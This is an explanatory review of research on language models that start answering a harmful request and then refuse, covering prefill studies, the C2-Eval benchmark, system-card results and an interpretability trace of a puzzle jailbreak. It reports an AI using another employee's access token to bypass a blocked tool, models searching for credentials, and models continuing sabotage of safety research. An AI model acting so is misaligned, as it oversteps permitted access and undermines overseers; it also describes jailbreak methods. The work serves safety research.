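# When language models begin to answer a harmful request and then refuse

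## How a response is written, and what counts as a reversal

A language model is a computer program that writes text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests. A refusal normally comes in the first few words of the response, but occasionally it comes later. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a letter that will humiliate a neighbour. The response opens, "Sure, here is a letter you could leave on her doorstep." The next sentence begins, "However, I cannot help with a letter meant to hurt someone," and no letter follows. A reversal is this change from starting to comply to refusing, within one response and without another message from the user.

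Researchers use several names for starting to answer a harmful request and then refusing. Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024) noticed the behaviour in Llama2-Chat, an openly released model from Meta, and titled their paper *Course-Correction* after it. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) uses the term "comply-then-refuse". An answer that begins with a refusal and then goes on to harmful content is a failed refusal, not a reversal. Tian et al. (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, studied models that write code and found nine such answers in one group of ten requests.

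On the usual definitions, a reversal requires very little compliance. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* examined 766 refusals that its own detection method had let through at least once (so the sample gives no overall rate) and found 31 that opened as if complying. In 29 of those, the model declined before writing any of the requested content. This differs from stopping halfway through a set of dangerous instructions, when the reader already has half of them. Published counts can put these two cases in different categories. The coding rules in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, classify a response that delivers a recognisable part of the task as partial compliance, but treat meaningful lead-in text before a refusal as only a feature of the refusal.

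### One token at a time

A model writes its response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it takes in the user's request and whatever it has already written in reply, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model then picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, and adds it to the text. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end of the response.

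In symbols, if x is the request and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the response, then

P(response | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

When the model computes each factor, everything to the right of the bar is already fixed. In an invented example, a model faced with a harmful request gives "I" (as in "I cannot") a probability of 0.97 and "Sure" a probability of 0.03. About three runs in a hundred will begin with "Sure", and the model then has to continue from that word, regardless of the 0.97 it gave "I". Under greedy decoding, where the software always takes the most probable token instead of drawing at random, no run would begin with "Sure".

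The first token of a response often indicates whether the model will refuse. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) collected repeated answers from two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to questions that test for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. For Llama, the token "I" began the large majority of refusals and almost none of the compliant answers, which most often began with "The" (31.2%) or "To" (28.2%). Qwen showed the same split when "As" (from "As a language model") was counted with "I" as a refusal opening.

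This procedure never removes a token. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) write in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* that "there is no taking back tokens that have been generated". To work around this, they trained models to produce a special reset token after an unsafe start. The software that serves the model then hides everything before that token and shows the user only what comes after it. The hidden words stay in the model's input while it writes the replacement.

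A model that has begun to comply can only add more words. It can reverse only if training has made a refusal a probable continuation of the compliant text.

### Where refusals come from

In pretraining, the first stage of training and the one that uses by far the most text, the model learns to predict the next token. The resulting base model continues whatever document it receives. It has not yet been trained to act as an assistant or to refuse requests, although the text it learned from must contain many refusals. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base model Llama-2-7B and to the chat model that Meta made from it. A judge model rated 68.6% of the base model's answers harmful and none of the chat model's.

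Developers produce that difference in the later stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example answers. Training raises the probability of each token in an example, given the request and the tokens before it, so the model learns to imitate such answers. Some of the examples are refusals, which tend to have a fixed structure. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), which studies how the structure of such examples affects a model, includes the instructions for rewriting them. Each answer to a harmful request must begin with a clear refusal statement, followed by at least two sentences of explanation. If the refusal is elsewhere in the original answer, the rewriter moves it to the front, so an example that contained a reversal would no longer have one.

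Developers then train the model on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own responses, a scoring model built from human judgements rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more probable. Direct preference optimisation skips the scoring model and works from pairs of responses, raising the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Developers use both methods to reward refusals of harmful requests. "Safety training" is whatever part of these later stages teaches a model to refuse, and it strongly affects how responses begin. Refusal openings are stock first words such as "I cannot" and "I apologize", and Qi and colleagues found that the Llama chat model started with one of these two phrases 96.1% of the time on the same 330 instructions.

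Standard training, as Qi and colleagues describe it, rarely shows a model what to do once a harmful answer is under way. People who write example answers don't naturally write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. And a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful start for the scoring model to penalise. Models sometimes reverse anyway, which is odd given how little this training teaches them to do so.

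### Prefill

Reversals are hard to collect if a model refuses nearly every harmful request from the start and rarely opens with something like "Sure". Researchers usually get around this by writing the beginning of the response themselves. A prefill is text that someone else places at the start of the model's turn, and the model has to continue as if it had written that text itself.

Most uses of prefill are mundane. *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older help page from Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives an example in which a user asks for Claude's favourite colour, a developer starts the reply with "if I had to pick, it would be green because", and Claude supplies the reason. Developers also used prefills to skip introductory chatter or to force an answer into a given format.

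Researchers study reversals by prefilling the start of a harmful answer. Xu and colleagues took 500 harmful requests from an existing dataset, each paired with a harmful response of more than 80 tokens. They cut each response off after 10, 20, and so on up to 80 tokens, and placed the fragment in the model's turn. The number of prefilled tokens is the prefill depth. They sampled 20 continuations of each fragment, each at most 32 tokens long, and used another language model to check which ones were reversals. The share of reversals, averaged over all depths, ranged from about a tenth to well over nine tenths depending on the model.

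This design needs control over the hidden markers that separate the user's text from the model's, so Xu and colleagues tested only open models. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, closed models have since become harder to test in one respect, because Claude models from the 4.6 generation onward reject requests that prefill the final turn, though earlier ones still accept them.

Prefilling makes a reversal harder to interpret, because the model did not write the opening and may react to that fact. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example. Claude Opus 4.5 consistently picked indie games over blockbusters when asked to choose. When the researchers started its answer with a passage praising blockbusters, the model continued the passage for a while and then wrote that, speaking for itself, it would lean toward indie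 games. So when a model refuses after a harmful prefill, the cause may be the harm, the mismatch with what the model would otherwise have written, or both.

### Deletions, late warnings and half-answers

Some well-known cases look like reversals on screen but have a different cause. Fortune (2025) reported in January that when users asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about Tiananmen Square, the app began to type out information about the massacre, then deleted it and displayed "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." The German broadcaster DW saw an answer about Taiwan vanish seconds after the chatbot had written it. Two years earlier, in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose (2023) described Microsoft's Bing chatbot typing out a list of destructive acts, which was then replaced by a generic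 error message.

When text disappears from a response, some program outside the model has removed it, because ordinary generation can't remove a token. Fortune also noted that the censorship was far less consistent in smaller versions of DeepSeek's model that people ran outside the company's service. That fits an outside filter, but it would be weak evidence alone because the smaller versions are different models.

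Filters can also cut an answer short, leaving only a fragment. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that look for policy violations, over Claude's output as it streams to the user. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that when a classifier steps in, the response ends with its "stop_reason" field set to "refusal". If Claude itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. Anyone who sees only the screen may not know which has happened. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark for excessive refusal. The classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts and the model wrote a refusal to a further 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for roughly three quarters of the apparent refusals.

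A response counts as a reversal only if it leaves at least part of the request unfulfilled. A warning at the end of a complete harmful answer therefore doesn't count, even if it includes the words "I cannot recommend this". Xu and colleagues suspected that some models add a correction or caveat only after they have presented the harmful content.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive refusals, treats partial compliance as a response strategy of its own, in which the model gives general information that nobody could act on and never says that it is declining. Such a response contains no refusal, so it doesn't count as a reversal. Responses that do contain a refusal can be harder to classify. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* quotes one that begins, "I can help you with creative writing, but I cannot generate fake reviews". This sentence appears to move from compliance to refusal,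 but it could also be a polite formula for saying no, with the refusal almost certain from the first word.

### What an observer can check

Anyone with access to the model can test that suspicion. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) did so for reasoning traces, the working text that some models write before they answer. The method cuts the trace after each sentence, has the model write the rest afresh ten times from each cut, and uses a scoring program to rate how far each result complies. The same could be done with a visible answer. If nine of ten fresh continuations from "I can help you with" end in a refusal, the offer was part of a refusal all along. If nearly all of them comply, and most continuations refuse only once "However" is in place, the response was on its way to complying and changed course there.

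Without that access, an observer has to rely on traces left by the surrounding software. Text that vanishes suggests a filter. For Claude, the stop reason usually shows whether the model ended the response itself, since Anthropic's documentation gives "end_turn" as the value for a normal finish. Even one continuous answer may come from two models. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an option in which a classifier stops one model partway through a streamed answer and a second model continues from the partial text. A marker in the data records the switch, but an app that displays only the text might not show it. If the second model then declined, the app's user would see what looked like one model reversing itself, when one model had begun the answer and another had refused.

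A screenshot or pasted transcript can't show whether somebody prefilled the opening, whether a filter removed an earlier draft, or what the model would have written on another run. Automatic counts that look for refusal openings can also mislead. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* compared that method with judges who read the whole response. For GPT-5 mini, the automatic method gave a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with the judges' 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, which begins its refusals conversationally, the method gave 7.0%, compared with the judges' 11.5%. A method that reads only the first words will count a reversal as compliance.

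### Two questions

Reversals matter partly because they may help show how safety training changes a base model. Qi and colleagues argue that the change is concentrated on the first few tokens of a response, which they call shallow safety alignment. If safety training changed only those tokens, a model made to skip its usual refusal opening should continue much as its base model would. A reversal forty tokens into a harmful answer may therefore mean that safety training changed more than the first few tokens, at least in some models. But the base model might also have turned back at that point, in which case the reversal would be little evidence about safety training.

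A reversal could be explained in two ways. A tendency to continue the answer may compete with a tendency to refuse, which prevails late. Anthropic researchers who traced a reversal inside a Claude model did find distinct internal processes. Alternatively, the model may be completing a familiar pattern, because "However, I cannot" is common in written English and a system built to continue text will sometimes produce it when a sentence ends in the right place. If tendencies compete, the tendency to refuse should be measurable while the model is still complying, and strengthening it should make the refusal come earlier. If the model is completing a pattern, reversals should depend on wording and punctuation, and they should also appear in base models and in harmless text.

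## Observed cases and how often models turn back

In April 2024, Usman Anwar and colleagues wrote in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a survey of open problems, that language models lacked the ability to course-correct. If that were generally true, anyone who could get a model to write the first words of a harmful answer would get the rest too. Many jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) rely on this and aim only to make the model start by complying. Three months later, Xu and colleagues reported a counterexample in Llama2-Chat. They ran the prefill experiment described earlier on ten open models to find out how common such cases were.

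### How the test scores a model

They called the test C2-Eval. Its 500 requests, eight prefill depths and 20 continuations per fragment make 80,000 continuations per model. The score at prefill depth k is the share of continuations that turn back, averaged over the requests:

Corr@k = (1/500) × (r₁/20 + r₂/20 + … + r₅₀₀/20)

Here r₁ is the number of reversals among the 20 continuations of the first fragment, r₂ the number for the second, and so on. The overall score is the plain average of Corr@10, Corr@20 and the rest up to Corr@80.

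Suppose a test has three requests and a prefill depth of 10, and the model turns back in all 20 continuations of the first fragment, 11 of 20 for the second and 2 of 20 for the third. The shares are 1.00, 0.55 and 0.10, so Corr@10 is their average, 55%. A model that turned back 11 times out of 20 on every request would also score 55%. The score therefore doesn't show whether a model recovers reliably on some requests and hardly ever on others, or about half the time on all of them.

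### Results for ten models

The table gives the scores Xu and colleagues obtained, rounded to whole percentages. Size is the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Safety training | Score at 10 tokens | Average over all depths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct | 8 | yes | 96% | 96% |
| Phi-3 Small | 7 | yes | 95% | 89% |
| Qwen2 | 7 | yes | 85% | 85% |
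| Llama2-Chat | 7 | yes | 67% | 62% |
| ChatGLM4 | 9 | yes | 56% | 39% |
| Zephyr-β | 7 | yes | 31% | 21% |
| Qwen2 | 72 | yes | 17% | 18% |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 7 | no | 16% | 15% |
| Qwen2 | 1.5 | yes | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen2 | 0.5 | yes | 21% | 10% |

The survey's claim was roughly right about some models and badly wrong about others. All ten are old by now, and we can learn little about current chatbots from these figures, but the differences between the models still need explaining.

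Model size alone doesn't explain how often models turn back. Among the four Qwen2 models, which come from one developer and one generation, the 7-billion-parameter version turned back far more often than the version ten times as large. Xu and colleagues report this difference but did not test its cause. Size may have opposing effects, since a larger model is probably better both at recognising harm and at continuing a text in the way it began. Alternatively, the developer may have used different safety data for different sizes.

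Llama2-Chat and Vicuna v1.5 offer a better clue because they are the same size and both start from Meta's Llama 2, so they share their pretraining. Meta gave Llama2-Chat extensive safety training. Vicuna's developers trained it to imitate shared ChatGPT conversations, with no sign of safety-specific data. Llama2-Chat averaged 62% and Vicuna 15%. Since the models differ only in their later training, the gap must come from that training.

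This is some evidence that reversals don't come from pretraining alone. Testing the base model would give stronger evidence, but C2-Eval included no base models. Vicuna is an imperfect substitute because it learned from ChatGPT conversations, some of which probably included refusals of harmful requests. Safety training doesn't predict a high score either. All four Qwen2 models had it and three scored under 20%, so the content of the training seems to matter more than whether a model had any.

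Xu and colleagues sorted the requests by severity and found that Llama2-Chat turned back in about half of the severe and medium cases but in only 39% of the mildest group, which includes insults and copyright violations. They suggest that safety training concentrates on the worst harms. They also report that the model did especially well on white-collar crime and threats to national security, but the benchmark has only four requests about white-collar crime and eleven about national security, too few for firm conclusions.

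### How far to trust the scores

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged whether each continuation contained a reversal. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its verdicts and found that it reported a reversal in 14.6% of the cases that had none and missed 15.4% of the real ones. If those error rates held for every model, a model that never turned back would still score about 15%, which is what Vicuna scored, and one that always turned back would score about 85%. Llama-3-Instruct scored 96%, so the error rates must vary from model to model, and 100 verdicts are too few to show how. Errors of this size are too small to produce the gap between the top and the bottom of the table, but they make the order of the bottom four doubtful.

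The sampling settings may also have widened the spread. At each step, the software sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 70% of the probability. "However" would never appear at a point where it had a 10% chance and fell below that cutoff, but would always appear where it had a 75% chance. Because this setting exaggerates whichever way a model already leans, the scores aren't the probabilities that the models assigned to turning back.

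The fragments came from a public dataset of answers written by Llama-family models, so Phi-3 and Qwen2 were given openings written by another developer's model. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the test, and that the bias grows the more a model's own writing differs from Llama's. The table shows no simple advantage either way, since Vicuna, which is built on Llama 2, did badly and Phi-3 Small did well.

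### Why more harmful text sometimes brought more corrections

For several models, a longer harmful opening made turning back harder. ChatGLM4, for example, scored 56% after a ten-token opening but averaged 39% over all lengths. The scores of Llama2-Chat and Vicuna, however, fell at first and then rose as the opening grew.

Xu and colleagues proposed two explanations. A longer fragment gives the model more evidence that the answer is harmful, which might make it likelier to stop. Alternatively, a longer fragment may simply bring the model closer to the late warnings described earlier, which follow the harmful content. To separate these, the researchers gave GPT-4o a stricter question, whether the model had corrected itself before completing a harmful response. These are the results for Llama2-Chat, again with continuations of 32 tokens:

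| Prefilled tokens | Any correction | Correction before the harmful response was complete |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66% | 52% |
| 30 | 53% | 13% |
| 50 | 62% | 5% |
| 80 | 71% | 3% |

The rates in the first column fall and then rise again, while those in the second fall sharply. Vicuna follows the same pattern at a lower level, with 13% and 4% after ten tokens and 20% and zero after eighty. Most of what C2-Eval counts at the longer depths is therefore a warning attached to a harmful answer the reader already has, rather than a reversal. Llama2-Chat's average of 62% overstates how often it abandoned a harmful answer.

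The boundary between the two columns is slightly unclear. Xu and colleagues describe the stricter standard as an immediate correction, but they asked GPT-4o only whether the correction came before the harmful response was finished. A model that wrote two more harmful sentences and then stopped could have been counted in either column.

An example in their appendix shows how easily a continuation can meet the looser standard. The request was for help putting a virus on someone's computer, and GPT-4o found a correction in Llama2-Chat's continuation at four of the eight depths. Three of those continuations contain the phrase "It is important to note that intentionally spreading", and the fourth has "However, I must inform you that". All four break off at the 32-token limit before the sentence ends. None contains a refusal, and the text doesn't show whether the model would have gone on to refuse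 or returned to the instructions.

When the researchers allowed 256 tokens instead of 32, the share of timely corrections after a ten-token opening rose from 52% to 63%, so the short limit had hidden some real reversals. The share with any correction also rose with the length of the opening, from 79% after ten tokens to 91% after eighty. The researchers take this as evidence for the first explanation, that more harmful text helps some models recognise the problem. But the second explanation predicts the same rise, because a model that tends to end its answers with a warning will reach the warning more often when it starts nearer the end. The steep fall in timely corrections fits the second explanation much better.

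### What developers have published since

AI companies usually release a new model with a system card, a document that reports the results of their own tests and some by outsiders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to selected partners in April, distinguishes full-turn from partial-turn prefill. C2-Eval uses partial-turn prefill, but the prefill results in Anthropic's 2026 cards are mostly for full-turn prefill, which inserts complete earlier turns written as if by the model. For example, the model might be given a conversation in which it has apparently already written one cruel letter, and then be asked for another.

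After a full prefilled turn, the model begins a new response and can open with "I cannot". A refusal at that point breaks with the conversation so far, but it is not a reversal within one response. Anthropic calls partial-turn prefill the more powerful technique.

Full-turn results come from Anthropic's "automated behavioural audit". An investigator model runs simulated scenarios with the model under test and may insert harmful turns. Another model reads the transcripts and rates the behaviour from 1 to 10. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5 was about as susceptible to full-turn prefill as the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, and more susceptible than Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 is the same model with extra filters for public release. Anthropic ran a smaller set of misuse tests on Fable 5 with those filters on and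 found it harder to misuse overall than other recent public models, partly because the system passed requests to an older model in over half of the transcripts. The underlying model therefore has the weakness, but Fable 5 users might encounter it less.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rated Mythos 5.1 slightly more susceptible than Claude Opus 5 but less susceptible than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Some of these tests inserted text into the model's reasoning trace as well as its visible answers, which commercial users cannot do. The ratings can be compared only within one card, because between April and September Anthropic increased the number of scenarios from about 1,150 to 2,100 and changed the investigators and the judge.

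The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, gave each model a record in which it had already begun to sabotage AI safety research while working as a research assistant. The institute then counted how often the model actively continued the sabotage. In the results that Anthropic published, Mythos 5 did so 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 did not sabotage the research at all when it started without such a record.

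No user asked for the sabotage, so the test measures whether a model continues its own apparent misconduct and may have little to do with harmful requests. The other 86% can't all count as reversals, because a model could drop the sabotage without comment and do the assigned work. A small difference between low percentages can also produce a large ratio. In April, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue this sort of sabotage, and in the June test the corresponding rates were 2% and 1%.

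Even so, the results indicate that greater capability doesn't automatically make a model better at turning back. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had ever trained, yet on both measures it was worse than its immediate predecessors at turning back from a bad beginning. C2-Eval had found something similar two years earlier with Qwen2 72B.

### Cases that nobody forced

All of these tests supply the opening of the model's answer, and there is far less evidence of models turning back from openings they wrote themselves. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts and had another Claude model summarise them and look for surprising or worrying behaviour. The findings include a single case in which the model began a task involving harmful content, recognised this partway through and reversed its own work.

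Anthropic gives no transcript, so it isn't clear whether this happened within one response. In many training tasks the model acts on a computer over many steps, so "reversing its own work" may mean that it deleted or undid something, which a model that only writes text cannot do with its earlier words. One case in several hundred thousand also doesn't establish how often models turn back, because the search was for behaviour that would worry a reviewer, and a model that stops doing harm could easily go unnoticed.

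Broader counts may include other unforced cases. Anthropic found that, in 0.43% of training episodes, Mythos 5.1 used or searched for login credentials it should not have had. That figure includes episodes in which the model gave up or corrected the attempt without being told to, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. These would be reversals of a kind, although of an action rather than an answer to a harmful request.

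A model that notices a problem partway through does not always turn back. In a simulated session that Anthropic published, Mythos 5 had to submit a change to shared code, but the environment blocked the usual tool for security reasons. The model found another employee's access token. In its reasoning trace, it called using the token "ethically questionable" and then wrote, "Actually, wait. Should I be doing this?" A few words later, it decided to proceed, and it submitted the change under the other person's name.

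The clearest unforced cases in ordinary text are still the 31 in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. In nearly all of them, the model turned back before producing any of the requested content. C2-Eval, by contrast, starts from actual harmful content, up to eighty tokens of it. The reversals people are most likely to see may therefore have little in common with the ones researchers measure most carefully.

### From forced openings to ordinary use

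A forced opening removes the step that decides most cases. In ordinary use, the chance that a harmful request leads to a reversal is

P(reversal) = P(model starts to comply) × P(model turns back, given that it has started)

C2-Eval estimates something like how often a model turns back once it has started to comply, but not how often it starts. In an invented example, model A starts to comply with one harmful request in a thousand and turns back 96% of the time. Model B starts to comply with one in five and turns back 15% of the time. Model A therefore produces about one reversal per thousand requests, and model B about thirty. A user would see far more reversals from model B, even though it is much worse at turning back, along with 170 harmful answers per thousand requests that it never abandoned.

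The second factor may change when the model writes its own opening. Xu and colleagues suggested jailbreaking each model first and using its own harmful answers instead of borrowed fragments, but decided against it so that other researchers could use the benchmark without extra preparation. Anthropic has since found that a model's own openings also introduce bias. Its researchers collected internal coding sessions in which Claude models had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. They cut each session off just before the destructive step and had several models continue it. Anthropic reports that in earlier experiments of this kind, a model was more likely to act destructively when continuing one of its own sessions.

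Anthropic attributes this to selection. A session enters the collection only because the model that produced it went wrong, so the same model is likely to go wrong at the same point again. The researchers now average results over sessions from several models. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it is a less direct measure of what any one model would do after its own mistake.

Similarly, whether a model turns back after starting to answer a harmful request could depend on why it began to comply. If random sampling happened to pick an improbable "Sure", the model still strongly favoured refusing, and a quick reversal seems likely. If the model didn't recognise a disguised request as harmful, its own opening words won't necessarily change that. C2-Eval uses openly harmful requests, most of which a safety-trained model would have refused from the first word, so its scores are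 probably a better guide to how often models turn back in the first case than in the second.

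## Inside one reversal, step by step

When someone disguises a harmful request, the response alone doesn't show whether the model recognized the harm just before refusing or a whole sentence earlier. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for that moment inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They hid the word "bomb" in a short word puzzle and asked Haiku to solve the puzzle and explain how to make the object it named. Haiku wrote the solution as a one-word sentence, added a full sentence of rough instructions, and began the next with "However, I cannot provide detailed instructions". Unlike the model in most of the *Refusal-Gated Decoding* cases, it had given part of an answer before refusing. When the researchers made the same request without the puzzle, Haiku refused from the first word.

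### What an attribution graph is

Haiku computes each token in a stack of layers. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information at a single token. The researchers found the artificial neurons in the MLP layers hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. So they trained a second network to imitate the MLP layers using 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that are often easier to tie to a concept. Only around a hundred features are active at any one token. They labelled features by reading texts that activate them, and grouped features with similar meanings.

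An attribution graph is a diagram of how the active features led to one particular token. Its points are mostly features, and its lines show how much each one raised or lowered another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, define the line from feature s to feature t as a product:

contribution of s to t = activity of s × weight from s to t

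If the contributions to t add up to more than its threshold, t becomes active. In an invented example, a feature that makes the word "However" more likely has a threshold of 4. A "new sentence" feature contributes 3 and a "harmful request" feature contributes 2. Their total of 5 activates the "However" feature, though neither contribution would be enough alone.

The sum is this simple only because the researchers hold attention fixed, using a record of which earlier tokens Haiku attended to and how strongly. A graph can show what information moved from one token to another, but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the first "Sally", but it doesn't show how Haiku found the right earlier word, which is the part one would want to know.

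A graph describes the imitation, which may reach the same token by a different route than Haiku does. To check whether Haiku follows the route in the graph, the researchers change the activity inside Haiku itself. For a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, Haiku wrote "Sacramento".

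### From the puzzle to the refusal

The researchers used the openly worded request as a baseline. Features for "bomb" and "make" together activated features for making a bomb, which activated features for dangerous weapon requests and then features for harmful requests in general. Safety training seems to build these general features out of narrower concepts from pretraining. Refusal features activated next and raised the probability of "I", the usual first word of Haiku's refusals.

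The puzzle kept this chain from starting. Haiku had to take one letter from each of several words. Each letter separately raised the probability of outputs that contained it, and their combined effect favoured the solution. In the graph, Haiku didn't combine the letters into the concept of a bomb before it wrote the word. The spelling errors fit this account. Haiku had about a 10% chance of garbling the end of the word, which would be strange if it had already represented the whole word.

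Once the word was in the response, it became part of Haiku's input, and features for bombs and explosives became active, but Haiku still didn't refuse. Two features that seem related to harmful requests or refusals reached only about 30% and 10% of their highest levels under the open request, and the most probable next word was "To", at 87%. Lindsey and colleagues think Haiku had represented the topic (bombs) and the type of request (instructions for making something) without connecting the two. They trace the next words, "make a bomb", mainly to copying and grammar, and found no strong path towards a refusal at that stage.

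By writing those words, Haiku restated the request without its disguise. The features for making a bomb rose to about 80% of their level under the open request, and harmful-request features also became active. A separate experiment in the same paper gives some evidence that a model's own words can help it recognize a danger it had missed. The researchers asked for an advertisement that combined two household cleaners that give off toxic gas when mixed, and suppressed the features for that danger while Haiku read the request. Haiku wrote the advertisement but eventually added a warning. The researchers attribute the warning to the product names in Haiku's own answer, where they had not suppressed those features.

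After "To make a bomb" and a comma, Haiku gave about a 5% probability to "I" followed by a refusal. One word later, about 30% of completions still avoided a real answer, for example by mentioning unspecified chemicals and then declining to give instructions. These figures don't show that a refusal was becoming more likely, because the 5% covers only refusals that begin with "I" at that exact point, while the 30% covers various ways of evading the question.

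In the response the researchers traced, Haiku named a specific ingredient, which had a probability of 56%. After that, the probability that it would name another ingredient was usually above 99% until it reached the end of the sentence or clause. The researchers found this by examining the plausible alternatives at each position by hand.

At the full stop, the probabilities for the next word changed abruptly. "However" rose to 59%, and "But" and "I" were at 12% each. In the graph, the harmful-request features combined with "new sentence" features, which become active at places such as full stops, to make "However" more likely. Another group of refusal features made "However" less likely and "I" more likely, so Haiku had two possible ways to refuse.

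Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, attributes the delay partly to a tension between grammatical coherence and safety mechanisms. According to the summary, many features push Haiku to finish a sentence it has started, even after it has detected that it should refuse. The interventions are better evidence for this explanation than the near-certain list. The list fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because a model with no tendency to refuse would also finish a familiar list with great confidence.

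### Changing Haiku's internal activity

The table shows how the most probable next word changed when the researchers altered particular features. "Frozen" attention means Haiku had to draw on the same earlier tokens as in the unaltered run.

| Point in the response | What the researchers changed | Most probable next word |
|---|---|---|
| After the one-word solution | nothing | "To", 87% |
| After the one-word solution | raised a "make a bomb" feature to 10 times its later level | "I", 85% |
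| After the one-word solution | strongly raised a general "bomb" feature | "To", 37% |
| After the sentence of instructions | nothing | "However", 59% |
| After the sentence of instructions | suppressed "new sentence" features, attention frozen | "I", 81% |
| After the sentence of instructions | suppressed "new sentence" features, attention free to change | "then", 98% |

When the researchers raised the "make a bomb" feature to ten times its natural level on the solution word, Haiku refused immediately. Raising more general "bomb" features never made a refusal the most probable outcome, at any strength they tried. It did raise the probability of an immediate refusal from almost nothing to 6%, and in one sample Haiku wrote "To make a bomb," and then refused mid-sentence. These results support the idea that the topic alone was not enough and that Haiku had to represent making a bomb. But the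 increase in the "make a bomb" feature was large, so the experiment shows that the feature can cause a refusal, not whether its weakness was the only reason the refusal originally came late.

The two results for the "new sentence" features are harder to interpret. With attention frozen, Haiku mostly dropped the word "However" and refused directly. With attention free to change, it continued to comply. The features therefore probably affect which earlier tokens Haiku draws on, as well as supplying a suitable first word, and the refusal probably depends on that effect. The graph can't show which tokens those were, because it treats attention as fixed. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the key mechanism is missing from their graphs. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention to attribution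 graphs, which could help identify the tokens involved here.

Lindsey and colleagues also found that removing the sentence boundaries from Haiku's response made the reversal weaker.

Besides its grammatical role, the full stop at the end of a sentence of instructions may be a place where Haiku gathers information about what it has written. In several of their case studies, the researchers saw Haiku store important information on punctuation and line breaks. When it wrote a rhyming couplet, for instance, features for possible rhyme words became active on the line break before the second line. Changing those features on the line break altered the rhyme, while the same change on other tokens had no effect. Gathering information at the full stop would fit the role of attention, but nobody has shown that Haiku did so here.

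The trace supports the claim that once Haiku had detected the harm, the end of a sentence made a refusal much more likely. The end of a sentence wasn't enough by itself, since the one-word solution also ended in a full stop and Haiku went on to comply, presumably because the harmful-request features were still weak. It wasn't necessary either, because Haiku sometimes refused after a comma.

The same paper contains a harmless example of an answer that changes from complying to refusing partway through. The researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Joshua Batson, one of their own group, and it said it couldn't confidently do so. They then strengthened the features that normally signal a known answer. At five times the reference level, Haiku began to describe Batson as a researcher with several papers, then wrote in the same sentence that it could not confidently cite a title. At fifteen times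 the reference level, it answered with an invented book.

### When coherence sustains a refusal

Pressure to finish a sentence can also keep a refusal going. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey describe a failed jailbreak of Haiku. They spelled out the word "bomb" letter by letter instead of hiding it in a puzzle, and Haiku refused. They had expected a case halfway between the open request and the successful jailbreak, but the graph contained no features that seemed specific to making a bomb. The "bomb" features led directly to the harmful-request features, with little contribution from the word "make".

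If that was right, changing "make" to a harmless verb shouldn't matter. Chen and Lindsey asked how to detect a bomb, with the word still spelled out, and Haiku refused again. It wrote, "I do not provide advice about creating explosives or weapons", although the question was about detecting one. Haiku answered the same question when the researchers used ordinary spelling, and even when they used the original puzzle.

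The researchers then traced the word "creating". Haiku had opened with "I do not provide", so it had to name something to refuse. According to the graph, it combined the topic of bombs with a tendency to name something harmful, and so described a request that the user hadn't made. When the researchers suppressed the features for saying "bomb", Haiku instead declined to help with identifying or detecting particular people or groups, which it does normally refuse. When they suppressed the refusal features, it completed the sentence with "bomb detection", an accurate description of the question.

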